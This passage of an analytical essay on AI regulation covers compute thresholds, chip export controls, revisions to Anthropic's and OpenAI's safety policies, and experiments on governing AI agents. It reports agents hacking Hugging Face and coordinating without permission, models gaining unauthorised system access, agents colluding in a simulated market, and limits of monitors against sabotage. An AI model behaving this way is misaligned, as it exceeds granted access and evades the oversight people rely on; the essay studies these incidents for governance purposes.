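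They lost because of the Act's definitions. A device counted as a digital audio recorder only if it could copy a "digital musical recording". The Act defined this as an object, such as a compact disc, that held only sounds and material incidental to them, and it expressly excluded objects that held computer programs. A hard drive holds programs, so music on it was not a digital musical recording, and a device that copied from a hard drive was not a digital audio recorder.

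A lower court had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, because any manufacturer could escape it by passing music through a computer first. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) conceded for the appeals court that this might be true, but wrote that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole".

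Whether the Act failed depends on what one thinks it was for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* quotes a Senate report on preventing serial copying and concludes that Congress completely failed to achieve that aim. O'Scannlain quotes the Senate on protecting people's right to copy music for themselves and finds the Rio entirely consistent with that aim. Congress's bargain included both aims, but only the protection for personal copying survived.

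Royalties also fell. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses* records $3.7 million in royalties for 2001. In 2017 the Copyright Royalty Board (2017), which oversees the fund, stopped accepting filings about its distribution because the royalties collected in 2016 would not cover the cost of managing and distributing the fund.

This was mainly environmental change. People moved their music to computers because compression and the internet made that convenient, and they would have done so without the Act. Manufacturers could have exploited the gap deliberately, as the lower court feared, but avoiding a royalty of at most $8 was only a modest incentive.

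Congress could have saved part of the scheme with a better definition. It had good reason to exempt computers, which people bought mainly for purposes other than copying music, but it could still have covered portable players that copied music from them. The Rio's maker would then have owed royalties. The copying controls would still have failed, because they relied on codes that MP3 files generally lacked, and a player with the controls would have treated each file as an original.

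### A ceiling that kept rising

Both causes can affect the same rule, as they did when the US government tried to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It required exporters to obtain permission for any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit, so officials kept raising it, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts:

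| Year | Limit (millions of operations per second) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

Officials raised the limit more than 400-fold in nine years. Each increase addressed overinclusion, since there was little point in restricting machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere.

Raising the limit on computer speed could not deal with clusters. By the late 1990s, anyone could link many cheap computers into a system faster than most supercomputers, with no single machine above the limit. The speed of one machine was no longer a useful proxy, however quickly the limit was revised, but the government kept measuring it until 2006.

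### Why AI laws count computation

AI laws use a related measure, the total number of operations a developer performs to train a model. A company can calculate this total before training starts. Suppose it has 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law, after about 96 days. An outsider who knew how many chips the company had and how long it ran them could roughly estimate it too.

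Few other measures offer this. According to the copy in AGORA, California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of dangerous capabilities does badly on all three criteria, since nobody can run it until the model exists.

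The thresholds differ from place to place:

| | Training computation | Further test for the fullest duties | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Since August 2025 |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Since January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | From January 2027 |

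Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the figure is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the figure as posing systemic risk. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as in California's law, the figure is part of the definition, so a model below it is not a frontier model. All three laws place their main duties on the company that trains the general model, unlike the specialist-only rules that backfired in Laufer and colleagues' model.

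The revenue test spares small companies the cost of writing a full safety framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the computation test has to provide only a high-level report on each model. A start-up with rich investors and no product could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models under the lighter duties. A company cannot avoid the full duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary, because the laws count the revenue of every company under the same control.

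### How the proxy weakens

Computation is a useful proxy because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, but at least three developments weaken this correlation.

The first is cheaper training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the price of computation halves every two years, that accounts for only a fourfold fall. The remaining factor of 50 must have come from elsewhere, such as better training methods and more suitable chips. As methods improve, a developer can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more companies above it, including some whose models are no longer remarkable.

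Distillation also weakens the proxy. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. If the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the student 10²⁵, the student falls well below the American thresholds. An early text of New York's law, on the New York State Senate website, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause. It counts fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model, but it does not clearly count the teacher's training towards the student's total. The EU Act's preamble counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which would include generating the teacher's answers but not necessarily training the teacher.

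Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. The American laws count computation used in the original training run and in later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, but not computation used to answer customers' questions. A model just under the threshold could therefore outperform one just above it if it used enough computation on each answer.

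Developers could make any of these changes without intending to escape the law, because they already want to save money through cheaper training and smaller models. A regulator who saw capable models appear below the threshold could not tell from that alone whether anyone was trying to avoid it.

### What companies have done so far

A developer might deliberately avoid the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by stopping a training run just short of it, or by dividing the work so that no single model crossed it. People who worry about thresholds often predict this, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives no example of it. Such avoidance would be hard to detect because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

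Under the present American laws, crossing the threshold requires a company to publish documents and report incidents, but does not stop it from releasing the model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. Holding back a better model to avoid these duties would make little sense, because the developer would probably lose far more than that in sales.

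There is better evidence of companies staying out of a market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule, companies comply or evade it, the government decides whether to step up enforcement, and companies may then withdraw. They report that Meta and Apple have released their newest AI models late in Europe, or not at all, and have blamed legal uncertainty. The delays are real, but the companies giving this explanation also want the rules relaxed. Some companies do the opposite and adopt the strictest rule everywhere, as Apple did when it switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

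### Chips built to fit the limits

The clearest example of strategic adaptation in AI law comes from export controls on chips, where compliance can cost a company billions of dollars in sales. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, but only for chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, slowed the data exchange on its A100 chip, left its AI arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did much the same with the newer H100, which became the H800.

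This was avoidance in Kane's sense, because the new chips complied with the rule but undermined its purpose. The rule applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia designed the new ones to miss the condition that mattered less to its customers.

The department took a year to close the gap, which it did in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of computing power relative to a chip's size, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. It also waived the usual 30-day wait, so the change took effect within a week of the announcement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the new limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

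Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, which helps in running a trained model. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 too, and that it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

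Some buyers turned to smuggling. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips using false paperwork and labels. Because smuggling is evasion, better definitions do not stop it. Enforcement requires inspectors and ways of tracking where chips end up.

Over three years, the company redesigned its products, smugglers evaded the controls, and the government changed its policy. In the first round, the company adapted faster than the regulator. In the second, the government again took more than a year to respond to a compliant chip, then reversed its decision within months. Officials had changed their minds about how much to restrict, as the chip industry had pressed them to do, so the agency's slowness cannot explain the reversal.

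### Laws changed before they took effect

Lawmakers have also revised AI laws before companies could respond to them in practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum criticising it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026.

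| | Original version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Computation | Revenue above $500 million, in addition to training a frontier model |
| Distilled models | Covered if computation cost over $5 million | No separate clause |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the changes brought the law closer to California's. That makes it easier for companies to comply with both. But the lower fine does not make the law more specific, and dropping the clause on distillation removed a protection against one of the main ways computation can become a bad proxy.

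The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies that had bet on a delay saved the money that others had already spent preparing. Lucas would have expected both groups to remember this at the next deadline. If companies come to doubt that a date will hold, fewer of them will prepare for it, and lawmakers will find it harder to keep.

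A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The framework is voluntary on paper, but what Ostrom calls the rule in use may not be, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for weeks has good reason to treat a request as an order.

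An unwritten rule is harder to game, because nobody knows exactly what it prohibits. But companies cannot plan for it, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly.

OpenAI has proposed a written federal law instead. Khan (2026) reviews the proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The law would require a government evaluation before each release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. The law would also override state laws such as California's. Khan warns that if Congress overrode these first, working state laws would disappear before the federal evaluators had agreed on methods for measuring the risks. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival proposal that would let the government block or reverse a release. Both companies were trying to shape the law that would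 govern them, which the households in Lucas's equations could not do.

### The case for a crude line

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this criticism. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who pointed out that a speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The article warns that a threshold of this kind can quickly go out of date, but concludes that one is almost certainly necessary for regulating frontier models.

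The alternative is to write the purpose into the law. American antitrust law has done this since 1890 by banning agreements "in restraint of trade" and leaving courts to work out what that means. But those courts were judging familiar business practices. Khan notes that there is still no agreed way to measure some of the most serious AI risks, such as a loss of control over a model. A law that banned dangerous models without defining "dangerous" would mostly lead to disputes over which models it covered.

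How carefully a threshold needs to be drawn depends on what happens to those who cross it. In California, a company that the law covers unnecessarily has to publish some documents, so overinclusion does little harm. It does far more harm under an export limit, where a chip company on the wrong side loses a large market. A badly drawn line also does more harm there, because the company has a strong reason to redesign its product. Crude thresholds are therefore much easier to defend in disclosure laws than in bans.

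For disclosure laws, covering too few models is a more serious problem than covering too many. California's legislature recognised in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. Yet the law only encourages, and does not require, developers to report serious incidents involving models below its threshold. If such a model became dangerous, the state might learn of it late, even with a yearly review of the law's definitions.

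The threshold number of operations determines only whether the law applies to a company. California and New York largely let each large developer covered by the law decide which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them.

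## How AI companies' own safety policies have changed

Anthropic began writing such rules for itself in September 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and on 2 December 2026 it listed version 3.4, from July, as the newest.

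The biggest change came in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

### The promise to pause

The first version was a set of if-then commitments. It described levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and paired each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If a model was about to reach the next level and the matching safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were.

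The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, and the safeguards they required were nearly within reach. It left level 4 and beyond largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood more, so its promise was vaguest about the most burdensome safeguards.

Anthropic hoped that the policy would lead its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. Persuading them mattered most for the highest levels, where Anthropic doubted that one company could provide adequate safeguards alone.

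The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

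### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its safety policy, it admitted that it had not met every requirement of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

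Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. This brought the written rule closer to what Ostrom calls the rule in use. The change may have been sensible, since rushed tests are worse than slightly late ones. But the company found the lapses, judged their seriousness and rewrote the rule itself, without needing outside approval.

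Another change came at a more awkward time, just before Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective on 14 May, amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats that the level 3 security standard had to protect against. Before that, the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

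The rest of level 3 did take real work. Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led the work on version 3.0, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the written requirement gave them a common goal. His view is plausible, though nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy.

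### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the version before.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
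| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not raise its own |
| Future safety work | Higher levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |

Anthropic also began to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it decided to go ahead. They cover models that only its staff use if the company thinks these pose significant extra risks.

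Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but it gave up commitments about the future. For example, protecting a model from theft by a hostile state is now a recommendation to the industry rather than a commitment of its own. Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

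Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the new approach, they could all keep weaker safeguards while each waited for another to strengthen its own. Under the old approach, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

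Anthropic changed the research threshold two weeks after saying that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old one, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the old threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement. But Anthropic had just published a report on that kind of risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, so a wish to avoid writing one is a poor explanation for the change.

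Anthropic has continued to adjust the policy. In version 3.1, it clarified that the new research threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. Doubling the pace is probably harder, since progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic also stated in that version that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

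The roadmap's goals vary in difficulty. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them: launching ambitious research projects on information security and completing an internal report. Launching a project is only a proxy for better security, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects.

Another, harder goal was for Anthropic to automate the search for holes in its classifiers and do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. The company was only moderately confident of achieving this by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing the automated method with bounties run that spring and summer. Anthropic itself ran the comparison and judged whether it had met the goal it set.

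### Rivals and inconclusive tests

Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because of competition. If it paused to build safeguards and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It had once expected governments to solve this problem, but they moved slowly and came to care more about competitiveness.

The thresholds had also failed to show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they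 end.

Companies may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels on their own. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The argument about competition is reasonable, but every developer can make it. In Mawelle, any family could have defended building another net by pointing out that its neighbours would build one anyway. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

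### Why a costly trigger distorts the measurement

Another reason Anthropic gave was that under the old policy, it had an incentive not to conclude that its own model had crossed a threshold. The company made that decision itself, and if it decided that the model had crossed one, it might have to pause for years.

Suppose that failing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold would cause a company a loss of 100, an invented figure that includes the harm and the damage to its reputation. The company will declare a crossing if 100 times the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is greater than the loss from declaring.

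| What a declaration requires | Cost | Company declares if the probability is above | Decision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifiers | 10 | 10% | Declares |
| A long pause | 80 | 80% | Does not declare |

In both cases the company has the same evidence and reaches a different decision. An outsider who hears that a model has not crossed the threshold can't tell how much this reflects the model and how much the consequences of saying otherwise. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff can choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how much proof to demand. The more ambiguous the tests are, the more these choices matter.

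Many rules fail because people change the behaviour that the rule measures. Mexico City's drivers may have bought second cars to get around a ban based on number plates, but the plates were still as easy to read. Anthropic's old policy created an incentive to distort the measurement itself. It depended on an accurate assessment of the model, but penalised the assessor for one of the two possible answers. Campbell's law predicts that such an incentive will corrupt the assessment.

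Anthropic's actions fit this account. In May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model needed level 3 safeguards, it applied them as a precaution, at what it later called a reasonable cost. It saw no way to comply at higher levels without pausing or coming close to it, and Karnofsky thought the policy was damaging the company's assessment of risk at those levels. He was well placed to know, although he also wanted to change the policy. Nobody has shown that Anthropic concealed that a model had crossed a threshold.

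Version 3.0 made the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous much less serious for Anthropic, but disputes over thresholds have continued. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed what the Risk Reports say about models automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

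Declaring a model dangerous now has fewer consequences for Anthropic, but it also achieves less. Under the old policy, admitting that a model was dangerous would have triggered a pause, which the whole industry would have noticed. Anthropic can now publish a report that calls the risk unacceptable and release the model anyway, and Williams and Freund doubt that this would cause the same alarm.

### The charge of broken promises

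Some people outside the company felt deceived. They said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. These critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure. They argued that if the leadership can rewrite a commitment once it becomes inconvenient, the commitment was only ever a statement of current intentions.

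Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, which he had helped METR to devise in 2023, and that he had always expected the first attempt to need fundamental changes. He thinks a rigid promise made before anyone understands the problem can force a company into a major sacrifice that does little for safety. He also thinks ambitious but achievable goals motivate people better, and that teams given an impossible standard set the wrong priorities. He does not rule out that Anthropic should one day pause alone, but expects that doing so in the current political climate would make it look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He conceded that there was probably some truth in the complaints about promises, though he had seen few specific examples, and he wished the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

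The documents give each side some support. Anyone who read the footnotes could find the escape clause. But Anthropic had also described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought this was binding.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, included version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy in a list of complaints about the company. He also objected that its separate framework for complying with state law has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

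Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but warmed to it. They saw three options for a company that could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little to the existing danger even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the roadmap and the Risk Reports.

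They are right to prefer honesty if the promise really was empty. But a company can still be embarrassed by breaking a promise that it was probably going to break, and Karnofsky himself had counted on embarrassment to make these policies work. Anthropic has also given people a reason to put less trust in its next promise.

### OpenAI and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI adopted a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, within months of Anthropic's. In April 2025 it added its own escape clause, under which it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This was slightly stricter than Anthropic's clause at the time, which a rival could trigger before releasing anything. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework, written to fit the new laws on frontier AI.

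Events that summer and autumn pushed both companies the other way. According to Benton, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

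OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

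Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models with internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In August, it announced changes to its practices.

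Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company did this voluntarily, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and it continued development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants the industry to slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is much looser than a threshold because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

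*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so a pause is evidently not always a commercial disaster. But one day's share price is little evidence about the fear behind version 3.0, which was that rivals would overtake a company that stopped developing models, not one that delayed a release.

Anthropic loosened its future commitments when competition was fierce and the evidence of danger was ambiguous, but both companies tightened their practices after something had visibly gone wrong. This differs from the steady decay that Kling's thesis predicts. An incident settles arguments that a capability test cannot, because nobody can dispute that a model got onto the internet. But learning from incidents is a good method only if the early ones are small.

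### A finding of low risk and what it rests on

METR also examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

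If the risk is low because models have weak capabilities, a clean record provides very little evidence about the safeguards. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at serious sabotage and, without monitoring, would succeed in only one of every 1,000. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 99% with monitoring that stops 90% of otherwise successful attempts, and still 91% with monitoring that stops only 10%.

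Now suppose that a later model would succeed in half its attempts if nobody were watching. With good monitoring, 5% of attempts would succeed, and with bad monitoring, 45% would. The two monitoring systems were just as different before, but the difference had almost no effect until the model improved.

This is close to Lucas's point that a good forecasting record under one policy is little evidence of how well a model will forecast under the next. A developer can learn more by planting fake attacks and counting how many its monitors catch, but such tests cover only the attacks that the testers, or current models, can come up with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that those abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it realises.

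### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about why these policies changed comes from the people who changed them. Karnofsky's account of the incentive not to declare thresholds is persuasive partly because it is unflattering, but it also justified what Anthropic wanted to do. The account from Benton, who had left the company, supports the general claim about competition but does not show the reasons for any particular revision.

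Twelve companies have such policies, but many of the others modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so they are not 12 independent cases. Each company also chooses its own requirements. When one meets its own standard, as Anthropic did with level 3, the standard may have forced it to act, or it may only have picked a standard it could reach.

Outside reviewers help, but within limits that the companies set. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing. About two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had far more access for this study, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the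 evidence could help other developers move faster.

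## Experiments with AI agents as the governed

A frontier safety policy is a rule for the company that builds a model. Companies now also run models as agents, and when many agents trade, share computers or divide up work, they need rules for dealing with one another. These rules apply to the AI systems themselves, and researchers can test how the systems respond.

### Participants that can be copied

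An AI agent counts as a participant if it chooses actions that advance some goal and chooses differently when the payoffs change, even if it has no feelings or human motives. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that AI systems already do this, sometimes with goals that nobody intended. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to that end and ignored the coin. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that training alone cannot guarantee what an agent will pursue, so designers should also arrange its surroundings to make complying its best option.

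Economists have long designed rules this way for people and firms. Tshilidzi Marwala points out in United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026) that these economists assumed human participants. AI agents work without breaks, learn quickly and can test every incentive in a system across thousands of interactions. If he is right, AI agents may find a loophole much sooner than people would.

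Familiar penalties are also less effective against AI agents than against people. A fisher in Mawelle who broke the rules still had to live in the village, but if a marketplace bans an AI agent, its operator can start an identical copy under another name, with no bad reputation and no fines to pay. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore argues that rules should hold the people or organisations that operate agents responsible, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

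### Törnberg's case for experiments

Good behaviour by each agent does not guarantee good behaviour by a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated without permission. Törnberg argues that the behaviour of a population of agents depends on its rules as well as on the models, and that AI research has mostly studied the models.

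He draws seven principles from research on human institutions, including Ostrom's, but does not assume they will work for AI. He proposes to test them by putting matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules, a closer match than anyone could achieve with villages. Agents are easy to copy, which weakens reputation among them but makes these experiments cleaner.

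Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them, so a journal might require whoever runs an agent to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting one. This could improve reviewing, or produce a flood of superficial reviews and groups of agents that approve one another's work. Researchers could compare the rule with voluntary reviewing by submitting papers that contain known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch under each system. He would also measure separately whether the agents stayed within their authorised goals, since a rule might make them both more productive and less obedient.

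He has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that applies five of the principles, but reports no results from it. Several other groups have already run experiments of roughly this kind.

### Fines in a simulated market

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules could stop AI agents from colluding. They used a Cournot market, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

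An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues found that agents in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm taking one product, which is more profitable than competing in both. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If they compete in both, the price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and restricts output to the most profitable level, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could then gain another 200 by selling 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if both forgo that gain.

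Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **No governance.** The agents simply pursued profit.
- **A written prohibition.** Every round, the agents read a notice that banned collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned that regulators might monitor them, but nothing happened to those who disobeyed.
- **Enforced public rules.** A program checked the market data for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Firms that improved could regain good standing. Each agent saw its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

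The researchers ran each regime 90 times, using three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) alone and in pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the concentration of each product's market and each firm's degree of specialisation with the competitive outcome.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
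| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

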